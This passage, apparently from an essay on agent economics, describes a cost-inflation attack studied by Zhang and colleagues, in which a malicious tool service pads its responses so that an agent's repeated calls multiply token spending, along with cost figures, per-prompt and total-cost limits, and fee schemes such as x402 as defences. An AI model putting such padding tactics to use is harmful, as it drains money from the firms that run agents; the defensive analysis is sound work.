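input tokens. Suppose that *P* is 1,000 and *T* is 5,000. Ten calls process 235,000 tokens, which cost $1.88 at Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million, and twenty calls process 970,000 tokens, which cost $7.76. Doubling the number of calls therefore quadruples the bill, although discounts for text that the model has already processed would reduce both amounts.

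In tests with six families of models, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive harmless session. Zhang and colleagues calculated a price for 69 attack sessions, and 51 of them cost more than ten cents. Deleting old results would stop the build-up, but agents then completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. When old results were compressed instead, agents completed 10 or 11 of the 12.

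The researchers also wrote software that limits the size of each prompt, the growth of the conversation, the number of repeated calls and the total cost. It stopped all 41 attacks they replayed. Such limits are uncommon. In a random sample of 95 public code repositories for connecting agents to tools, 17 had at least one safeguard of this kind and only one limited the cost.

A fee can cover the cost of reading if the attack comes in a message and the recipient keeps the money. Reading a 5,000-token email and writing a short answer costs about six cents with Fable 5.2, so a $1 fee would pay for 16 such emails. The same fee would cover less than a third of a session that costs $3.40. If a competitor sent 1,000 messages that each caused such a session, the recipient would spend $3,400 and receive $1,000, for a net loss of $2,400.

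With a limit of ten cents of computing per message, the firm would spend at most $100 on the same 1,000 messages and net at least $900. The limit has to be low enough for the fee to cover it and high enough for the agent to finish reading an honest request. Long or complicated questions could carry a higher fee, which the site could quote in its first reply. If the company that runs the inbox keeps the fees, as MCI Mail did, the firm has to pay the whole computing cost.

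In the attack that Zhang and colleagues studied, the firm's agent calls the service, so there is no incoming message to charge for. If the service uses x402, the agent pays for each padded page. At one cent per page, twenty pages would earn the attacker 20 cents and cost the firm up to $7.96, including the computing in the example above. The firm would need a single budget for the task that covers both payments and tokens.
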